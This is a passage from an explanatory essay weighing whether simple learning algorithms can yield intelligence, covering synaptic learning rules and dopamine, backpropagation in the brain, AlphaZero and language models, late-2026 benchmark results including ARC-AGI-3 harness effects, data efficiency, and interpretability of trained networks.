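Here Δt is the gap between the spikes, A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change and a gap of 60 milliseconds produces 5%. The rule strengthens inputs that could have caused the spike and weakens those that came too late.

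It is less clear how much animals use this timing rule. Neurons in a living brain fire irregularly and rarely repeat the same pairing 60 times. Whether lasting changes occur under such variable conditions is one of the great unsolved questions in neuroscience, according to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*. Most of what animals learn about, such as the route to a feeding place, also unfolds over much longer than the rule's window of a few hundredths of a second.

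A learning rule discovered in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, works over seconds. As a mouse runs along a track, one of its neurons may produce a plateau potential, a large and unusually long rise in voltage that starts in the neuron's outer branches. Inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after the plateau get stronger. On the next lap, the neuron fires at the place where the plateau occurred, so a single plateau has made it a place cell. Bittner and colleagues (2017) triggered plateaus artificially at places they chose, which showed that the plateaus cause the change.

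This is called behavioural-timescale plasticity. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, it needs neither repetition nor simultaneous activity in the two neurons, so it isn't Hebbian in the usual sense. Its time course is lopsided, which may let a neuron start firing slightly before the mouse reaches the place and so help predict what comes next. Researchers know some of the conditions that favour a plateau, such as a new environment, but not how the brain selects which neurons have one.

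### Dopamine and errors

None of these rules depends on whether what the animal did was a good idea. Dopamine, a chemical that neurons deep in the brain release widely, seems to supply some of that information. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

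Here r is the reward received, V(now) is the reward the animal expected a moment ago, and V(next) is what it expects from here on. Full versions also give less weight to rewards further in the future. Suppose a monkey learns that a light means juice, and the juice is worth 1.

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ | What dopamine neurons do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | fire in a burst |
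| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fire in a burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | carry on as normal |
| Light, but no juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | briefly fall quiet |

The match with recordings from monkeys was striking, partly because computer scientists had developed the formula for machine learning. Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. Rats that already know one cue predicts sugar normally learn little about a second cue presented with it, because the sugar is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. Dopamine can also strengthen synapses that were active a second or two earlier, which gives the brain a way of reinforcing what an animal has just done.

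The theory now has serious challengers. Jeong and colleagues (2022) gave mice sugar at random times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience, although the sugar should have become less surprising. They proposed that dopamine signals when an event is worth explaining, which prompts the brain to search earlier events for a cause. Coddington and colleagues (2023) argued that dopamine in one region sets how fast an animal learns rather than signaling the error. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine signals in another part of the striatum reflected how unexpected an action was, regardless of its reward. Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the original theory by showing that it can explain several seemingly conflicting results, given better assumptions about how animals divide up time. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that dopamine affects learning,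 but they disagree about what it signals, which may vary between brain regions.

The cerebellum has a more specific error signal. Each of its main output cells receives weak inputs from many thousands of thin fibres and one powerful input from a climbing fibre. In the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, and the synapses that were active just before get weaker. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that these signals also vary in size. It notes that existing data on eye movements don't support a proposed rule that contradicts the standard account.

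### Two rules in one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that excitatory synapses on the same neuron can follow different learning rules, although most theories assume they all follow the same one. The researchers watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. The synapses belonged to pyramidal neurons, which have two main sets of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Apical dendrites reach up towards the surface of the brain, and basal dendrites spread out around the cell body.

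A synapse on a basal dendrite tended to get stronger if it was active when the neuron fired, roughly as Hebb had suggested. On an apical dendrite, a synapse tended to get stronger if it was active at the same time as its neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. Stopping the neurons from firing reduced strengthening at the basal synapses, but strengthening continued at the apical ones.

This fits earlier evidence, discussed in *Synaptic Plasticity Depends on the Fine-Scale Input Pattern in Thin Dendrites*, that activity within a single dendritic branch can determine whether its synapses change. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* describes how learning can also make a whole branch more excitable. Inhibitory synapses seem to have their own patterns of change. When mice learned to fear a sound, according to *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial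 segment inhibitory synapses*, inhibitory synapses on the dendrites of hippocampal neurons reorganised, while those near where spikes start became more stable.

In UC San Diego's *groundbreaking study uncovers how our brain learns*, Komiyama says the discovery "fundamentally changes" how we understand credit assignment, the problem of working out which synapses are responsible for a result. That seems premature, because nobody has shown what the apical rule is for. The finding does count against the idea that the cortex learns by one uniform rule. But each of the two rules can be stated in a sentence and uses information available at or near the synapse, so a neuron that follows both still follows a short procedure.

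### Backpropagation in the brain

Artificial networks solve the credit assignment problem with backpropagation, but most neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do it the same way. In the two-weight network described earlier, the slope for the first weight was 1 × 3 × 2, where 3 was the strength of the second connection. In a brain, a synapse would therefore have to change according to the strengths of synapses further along, on other neurons. No known mechanism gives it that information. Signals normally travel one way along a nerve fibre, so the brain would need a return pathway whose connection strengths stayed matched to those of the forward pathway as both changed.

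Another difficulty is that errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. An artificial network also computes its output first and then sends the errors back in a separate step, while signals in the cortex travel in both directions all the time and affect neurons' activity.

The first difficulty was less serious than it looked. Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) replaced the matching return strengths with fixed random ones. If the random number in the example were 1, the slope would be 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, which is smaller than 6 but has the right sign, so the weight would still move the right way. If the random number were −1, the weight would move the wrong way at first. But in networks with many connections, the forward weights gradually align with the random return strengths, and the network learns. However, Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that this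 method and some related ones did much worse than backpropagation on large collections of photographs.

Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, based their model on the shape of pyramidal neurons. Their simulated neurons kept sensory signals and feedback from higher layers in separate compartments. A network of these neurons learned to sort images better than a network with only one layer. Another proposal is predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the difference. Each synapse then adjusts using only the activity at its two ends, but the overall result can come close to backpropagation.

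Evidence from living brains gives these ideas some support. Francioni and colleagues (2023) let mice control an image with the activity of a few neurons, some of which moved it towards a reward and others away from it. Signals in the neurons' apical dendrites differed between the two groups, as expected if each neuron received a signal suited to its own effect on the image. Dopamine spreads widely, so it couldn't easily provide such specific signals. But many learning algorithms would need them, so the result doesn't identify which algorithm the brain uses.

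*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* also mentions that artificial networks trained to recognise images or navigate develop responses similar to those of neurons in the corresponding brain areas. This is indirect and fairly weak evidence about how the brain learns, since different algorithms can arrive at similar solutions. How the brain might implement backpropagation remains an open question.

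### Imitating a single neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how far the simple units of an artificial network fall short of a real neuron. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the model accurately. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the way those receptors respond to combinations of inputs.

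Human neurons appear to be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that artificial networks of a given size are less accurate at imitating models of human neurons than models of rat neurons, and attributes the difference partly to human cells' larger and more elaborate dendrites.

These results are good evidence that comparing one neuron with one artificial unit understates what the neuron does. They don't show that intelligence needs such neurons, and the number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on the units used. Spieler and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds, and matched the rat neuron model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated how a neuron with fixed synapses responds, so their results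 don't show how complicated its learning is.

### What the microprocessor test implies

Better data may not be enough to close these gaps. The old processor that Jonas and Kording studied was much simpler than a brain, since all its transistors were of the same type. They also knew what a good explanation of it would look like, because engineers describe the chip as a set of modules that fetch an instruction, decode it, carry it out and store the result.

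In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. These results showed which transistors each game needed but not what the transistors do.

Other methods had similar limits:

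- Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as a neuron in the visual system might, but they had no direct role in setting its brightness.
- Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which parts influence which others got some connections right and missed others.
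- A method for finding the main patterns in the activity of all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Even so, it revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Brains differ from processors in many ways, so Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from one to the other. They tested only the start of three games, and think that simpler tasks, such as repeating one calculation, might have made the lesions easier to interpret. They also think maps have some use, since they couldn't have simulated the chip without one. They propose that neuroscientists test their methods on machines that people already understand.

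The test makes some common evidence about the brain look weaker, including evidence for specialised parts. If damage to a region stops a person from recognising faces, that region is necessary for recognising faces, but its actual job may be more general. The test also undermines the inference that complicated data must come from a complicated mechanism, because a few thousand identical switches produced rhythms and patterns that could pass for brain activity. A brain could therefore bewilder investigators even if its principles were fairly simple, though the chip is no evidence that they are.

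### What is well established

Neuroscientists understand some things about neurons well. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for the flow of charged particles through the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre. They used these equations to calculate that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Models of neurons still build on their work.

Experiments also provide direct evidence that changes in synapses store memories. Nabavi and colleagues (2014) taught rats to fear the artificial activation of one set of nerve fibres by pairing it with a shock. They then weakened the synapses of those fibres with one pattern of stimulation, and the rats stopped reacting with fear. A different pattern strengthened the synapses again, and the fear came back without any new shocks. Morris and colleagues (1986) showed that drugs that block NMDA receptors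 make it harder for rats to learn where things are, so the mechanism that detects simultaneous activity is important for ordinary learning too.

Researchers know less about how changes at individual synapses combine to produce learning. They don't yet know which learning rule operates at most of the brain's synapses, how the cortex determines which synapses to adjust when processing has several stages, or how a memory lasts for decades when cells keep replacing the proteins at their synapses. Most of the firm results come from simple tasks, such as learning to fear a sound or find a place. Nobody has tracked the synaptic changes through which a person learns a language or a method of proof.

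## What simple learning algorithms have achieved in machines

Engineers know an artificial network's learning algorithm because they wrote it, and they can inspect every weight at every step of training. Nobody can observe all of a person's synapses this way as the person learns a language. Trained machines are therefore the most direct test of the argument from the brain's complexity. A single machine that became intelligent through a simple learning algorithm would refute the claim that such algorithms cannot produce intelligence.

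### The bitter lesson

The best-known summary of AI's track record is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards it gets. He argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power have beaten all others by a large margin. In his account, researchers usually start by building in what they know about a problem, which works until computing gets much cheaper and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes theirs.

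Sutton's first example is chess. The computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. According to Sutton, this dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. He describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks the contents of minds are so complicated that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering such complexity. So he agrees that minds are complex but denies that the complexity has to be designed.

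Built-in human knowledge has evidently become less important, but it hasn't disappeared. The chess computer judged positions using about 8,000 features, many of which its designers had chosen with a grandmaster's help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful image-recognition networks also depend on human ingenuity. Their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. The examples are also all narrow tasks, so they can't show by themselves that the pattern extends to general intelligence.

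### Sutton's criticism of language models

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), Sutton disagreed with the many people who took his essay as a reason to build bigger language models. He thinks language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen if it does something. He also says they have no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing in the world and so gives the model no basis for treating one answer as better than another. He adds that models don't learn from unexpected events while people are using them.

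Patel objected that developers also train language models to solve mathematical problems, which gives the models a goal, and that some had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of an assumption by calculating but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

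Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic by thinking about it, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

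Sutton's remarks about goals apply better to a model's initial training on text than to the later stages, when developers reward it for getting things right. His criticism of language models does not support the complexity argument, because he rejects the claim that intelligence needs elaborate design. He complains that language models contain too much human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

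### The core of a language model

How simple are these models, then? Karpathy, in *microgpt*, goes through the 200-line program that learns to invent names. Each of its 1,000 training steps takes one name and averages the network's error over all its predictions. Backpropagation then finds g, the slope of this average error for each weight w. The program uses a common refinement of gradient descent called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

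m ← 0.85 × m + 0.15 × g

v ← 0.99 × v + 0.01 × g²

w ← w − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

The first average, m, smooths out the slope from one step to the next, and v tracks how large the slope usually is. The hats mark the averages after correction for having started at zero. The step size η begins at 0.01 and shrinks steadily. On the first step m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so every weight moves by almost exactly 0.01, however steep its slope. In the two-weight example, Adam would move both weights by 0.01, whereas plain gradient descent moved them by 0.01 and 0.06.

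The network is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and its definition takes fewer than 40 lines of code. It turns each character into a list of 16 numbers. A step called attention is the only one that passes information from one character to another. It compares the current character with each earlier one and copies information from those that match best. For example, after "emm" the network might pick up that a vowel came earlier. Two ordinary layers then process the result.

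Karpathy says that to get from this to a commercial model, developers use far more data, more than 100 layers, and thousands of processors running for months. They also replace some components with better ones and tune the settings with great care, because mistakes can waste millions of dollars. He says none of these changes alters the core algorithm.

### Nielsen's thousand lines

Microgpt doesn't refute Nielsen's prediction that no program of up to a thousand lines would implement artificial intelligence. He counted a computer as intelligent only if it could match or exceed human thinking, and a program that invents names like "karai" falls far short of that standard. A better comparison is nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects. Willison (2025) describes it as a complete system like ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines, including the web page where people type their questions. After four hours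 and $100 of training, it can hold an almost coherent conversation.

The 200 lines of microgpt could in principle do better with more data and more weights, but not on any real computer. On Karpathy's laptop, the program processes about 7,000 characters a minute with 4,192 weights. If training time grows in proportion to the number of weights and the amount of data, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take the laptop about 65 billion years. Useful language models therefore depend on code that makes training faster, though this code adds nothing to the learning algorithm.

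Whether Nielsen was right therefore depends partly on what counts as the program. The thousand lines might or might not include the programming language, the libraries and the instructions that run thousands of processors together. They don't include the training data, which supplies most of a model's knowledge. Nielsen also thought it unlikely that anyone would find an easily described neural network that implements AI. That prediction is more doubtful, because a transformer is fairly easy to describe, but whether it was wrong also depends on whether current systems match human thinking.

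### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

A system that learns without human examples is a purer test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, as Silver and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each possible move, along with a prediction v of the final result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches ahead from the position 800 times, guided by the network, and this gives it a better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, gradient descent lowers this error (plus a small penalty for large weights):

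(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

The first part improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second brings its initial estimates of which moves are good closer to the search's results, which makes the next search more effective. AlphaZero trained for nine hours on several thousand specialised processors, playing 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

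The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that programs like AlphaZero start from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that the designers had supplied the rules and the search method, and had chosen a type of network that suits patterns on a board. He thought AI needed more innate machinery of this kind and suggested, among other things, built-in ways of representing objects and causes.

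As Marcus pointed out, AlphaZero didn't start from a blank slate. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and a search method, but both are short, so what they supplied was still simple. DeepMind's later system MuZero (2020) was given only part of the rules and learned to predict the consequences of its moves. It matched AlphaZero at chess, though it still used search.

A more serious limitation is that board games are unusually easy to learn by trial and error. Both players can see everything that matters, the result is clear, and a computer can play millions of games in a day. AlphaZero shows that a simple learning algorithm can produce superhuman skill in such games when it has a great deal of experience. It doesn't show that such an algorithm can produce intelligence, because AlphaZero can only play these games.

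### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The best current language models are much more general. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

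The strongest evidence is in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) gives the best score when the set came out in July 2025 as about 5%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected many of the problems in between.

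AI systems have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines that can't be split in two by removing a single line, one can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI released what Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190* describes as solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof may contain errors, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (October 2026). Mowshowitz's later *AI #197* mentions an OpenAI paper that may develop new theory instead of just solving an existing problem, though a dispute about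 what the paper should have cited has cast doubt on that.

Results on longer practical tasks are good but less reliable:

- On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% in OpenAI's tests, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.
- OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. For more than a third of the questions, then, it was wrong at least once.
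- In software, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes how the new model simulated a car's suspension in Python, animated it, and produced drawings and a parts list for a radio-controlled version. This is an impressive demonstration, but one success doesn't reveal how often the model fails at projects of that length.
- InfoCity also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. This is the company's own rating and doesn't mean that the model can run a research programme by itself.

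Most of these figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in good results. The company says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Higher scores also don't always make a model more useful. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical respects, and mostly kept using a different company's model.

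Even allowing generously for all this, one kind of system can now prove theorems, write software and operate a computer, which is a wide range of problems. OpenAI doesn't publish its full training methods, but it says Astra builds on research in pre-training (the initial training on data) and reinforcement learning, the stages Karpathy describes.

### One model with two scores

It is harder to test whether such systems can solve new problems, because their training data may contain something similar to almost any question. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid this by using small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, which made the games, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

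ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

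| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same weights. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

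Reports of Astra's progress often ignored this difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

There is a case for judging the learning algorithm by either score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, but OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so taking it away is a little like making someone play chess while forgetting the plan after every move. In either case, the system includes more than the network. Yudkowsky, who thought that a mind's parts depend on one another, could point out that memory made a difference of 37 percentage points. But the added part is simple. It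 keeps the model's reasoning and shortens the record when necessary, and nobody designed it for these games.

In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs, and it made tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such help. Still, the system made these specialised parts itself when it needed them.

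With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI even after AI could solve the games. However, each test run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize estimated that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

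ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life. A developer could also train a model on similar games, which would make new ones more familiar. But solving a game without instructions requires more than repeating an answer from the training data, so the result is good evidence that these systems can solve at least some new problems.

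### Learning from what people wrote

A better reply from defenders of the complexity argument is that language models learn from text that human brains produced. Perhaps the brain's complexity gets into the machine through this data, and the simple algorithm only copies it.

At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, and about four letters per token, 10 trillion tokens of text contain about 40 trillion bits, more than 6,000 times the capacity of the human genome.

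Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer that plays quick games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. Its code contains hardly any knowledge of chess, but it learned from about 15 billion judgements by Stockfish, a chess engine that does look ahead and benefits from decades of human work. Anyone who examined only the transformer's architecture and learning algorithm would miss the source of its skill.

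Reinforcement learning reduces a model's dependence on human examples, because the model can learn from its own attempts if there is a way to check the answers. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a mathematical problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those in the other attempts less likely, with a strength of 0.25. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method like this to train R1-Zero (2025), and the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

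But R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Without that, it would hardly ever have produced a correct attempt to reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested several models before and after reinforcement learning. When they allowed many attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. This suggests that the training mostly made the models better at choosing among methods they had already learned from text. The models were small by 2026 standards, though. And a proof that no person had found can't have been in the training data, even if all its techniques were.

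Some complexity probably comes from human brains through the data. This doesn't support the complexity argument, which is that a simple learning algorithm can't produce intelligence however much data it gets. Text also records what people say, but not how their neurons produce it. A network that learns to continue a mathematical proof has to develop its own method, because the text doesn't describe one.

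Someone who doubts that simple algorithms can produce intelligence could instead claim that they can do so only by learning from something already intelligent. This may be true. AlphaZero learned to play board games without studying human games, but nobody has produced a system with general abilities without human data. The claim would still be a poor reason to call current AI unintelligent, since current AI does learn from people. Children also get most of their knowledge of history, science and mathematics from others.

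### How much data children need

Children typically hear fewer than 100 million words by their early teens. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. If a simple algorithm needs so much more data than a brain does, the brain may well have something that the algorithm lacks.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, considers several explanations for why children seem to learn language from far fewer words than the models do. Children may have innate knowledge. They also see and touch the things people talk about, and other people respond to what they say. Psychologists also give children much easier tests. Sight can't be the whole explanation, because blind children learn to speak well too. The genome is far too small to hold anything like the missing trillions of words, but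 evolution could have supplied useful inductive biases.

The gap also depends on how researchers train their models. Since 2023, the annual BabyLM competition has challenged them to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The first winner, a modified transformer trained by gradient descent, did better than Llama 2 on some tests of grammar and language understanding, though Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens. A simple algorithm can therefore learn much of English grammar from as much language as a child encounters, but not the broad knowledge or reasoning of a large model.

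Other researchers have used recordings of what children see and hear. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When they gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or words, although its designers made it associate words with whatever was in view at the time. Long and colleagues (2024) collected hundreds of hours of similar video from many families. Networks trained on more of this video did better, but they still recognised objects less well than networks trained on selected photographs. No network trained on a child's experience has yet matched the child's abilities.

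Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 complicate the comparison, because a model may need a huge amount of data for its initial training and then learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. The people tested also had decades of experience. So current systems seem inefficient mainly in acquiring general abilities, and less so in applying them to something new.

A system that needed 100,000 times more data than a child to become intelligent would still be intelligent, so the amount of data matters less to the complexity argument than it might seem. The need for so much data does support the difficulty claim, because good data is limited and training is expensive.

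### Critics who expect a different route

Many prominent critics of language models think a different learning method, or a different use of the same one, will be necessary. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and helped build the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that AI went through an age of scaling between about 2020 and 2025, and that new ideas will matter more from 2026 onwards. He thinks 100 times more resources would improve models but not transform them, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He compares models to a student who has practised programming contests for 10,000 hours, and people to one who has practised for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career.

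Sutskever said this about nine months before Astra's release. The ARC-AGI-3 results count somewhat against his claim about generalisation, although puzzle games are a limited test of it. The results don't count against his prediction about scale, because OpenAI may have needed new ideas as well as more computing power to achieve those scores.

LeCun, who proposed the six-module design, also thinks language models are the wrong route to intelligence, but he objects to what they predict and how they are organised, not to simple learning algorithms.

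According to Patel's summary, Sutton thinks that language models can't learn on the job and that no amount of scaling will change this. Astra does learn during a game. It forms a theory of the rules, tests it and keeps notes, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that such models can't predict what will happen. But its weights don't change, so it loses what it learned once the notes are gone. A person who plays for a week gets better without having to reread notes. Developers can save longer notes or retrain the model from time to time, but it is unclear how far that can replace continuous learning. One test would be to give a system the same job for a year and compare its progress with a new employee's.

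## Specialised parts that form during training

Yudkowsky thought a mind had to be a supersystem, whose parts depend on one another. Defenders of the complexity argument add that learning can't produce such parts. Researchers can test that claim by looking for interdependent parts inside networks trained by gradient descent, since test scores show only what a network can do.

### Looking inside a network

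Researchers mostly use three methods:

- **Recording activity.** They give the network two kinds of input, such as correct and incorrect sentences, and note which units respond differently.
- **Switching units off.** They set some units' output to zero and measure which abilities suffer. To make the test fair, they also switch off the same number of randomly chosen units.
- **Tracing causal paths.** They change the activity at one point, or calculate its effects, and follow the consequences through later layers to the answer.

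Recording can show what a unit responds to, but not whether the network uses that information. Switching units off can show whether it does, but a part may be necessary for a task without being specialised for it, as with Jonas and Kording's Donkey Kong transistors. Tracing gives the most detail, though it usually relies on a simplified copy of the network.

### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 tasks that neuroscientists often give to animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. The network was recurrent, meaning that its units feed signals back to one another, which lets them hold information for a while. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes how the trained units fell into 12 clusters, each active in only some of the tasks.

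With 12 clusters for 20 tasks, the network had to share operations between tasks. For example, several tasks that required it to respond in the direction opposite to a signal relied on some of the same units. Switching off different clusters impaired different tasks. *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019) reports that the network could also do some tasks when researchers gave it a combination of the instructions for others. To make it wait and then respond in the opposite direction, they added the instruction "respond opposite" to "wait, then respond towards" and subtracted "respond towards".

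*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) repeats the experiment with 11 tasks and two types of unit. Softplus units can't have negative output, while tanh units range from −1 to 1. For each unit and each pair of tasks, A and B, the measure of specialisation is:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit whose activity varies only in task A scores 1, and one whose activity varies equally in both tasks scores 0. A unit counts as specialised if its activity varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other, which gives a score above 0.5 or below −0.5. The table gives the results for two very different tasks.

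| | Softplus units | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on every task | over 95% | over 95% |
| Average score, ignoring the sign | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Specialised units | 74% | 30% |

The clusters therefore depended partly on the designers' choice of activation function. A plausible reason is that a softplus unit can output almost nothing in tasks where it isn't needed. The tanh networks did the tasks just as well, so the tasks didn't require clearly separate groups of units. As the title suggests, though, a network may have separate parts that don't correspond to individual units.

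### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by looking for places that respond more to sentences than to, say, lists of meaningless words. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach on language models. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025), they found a small set of units whose removal severely impaired the models' language.

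*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes the conclusion that these units form a language network. Setting a unit to zero can produce patterns of activity that later layers never received in training. If the method happened to select units with unusually extreme activity, removing them could damage almost anything the model does, including language.

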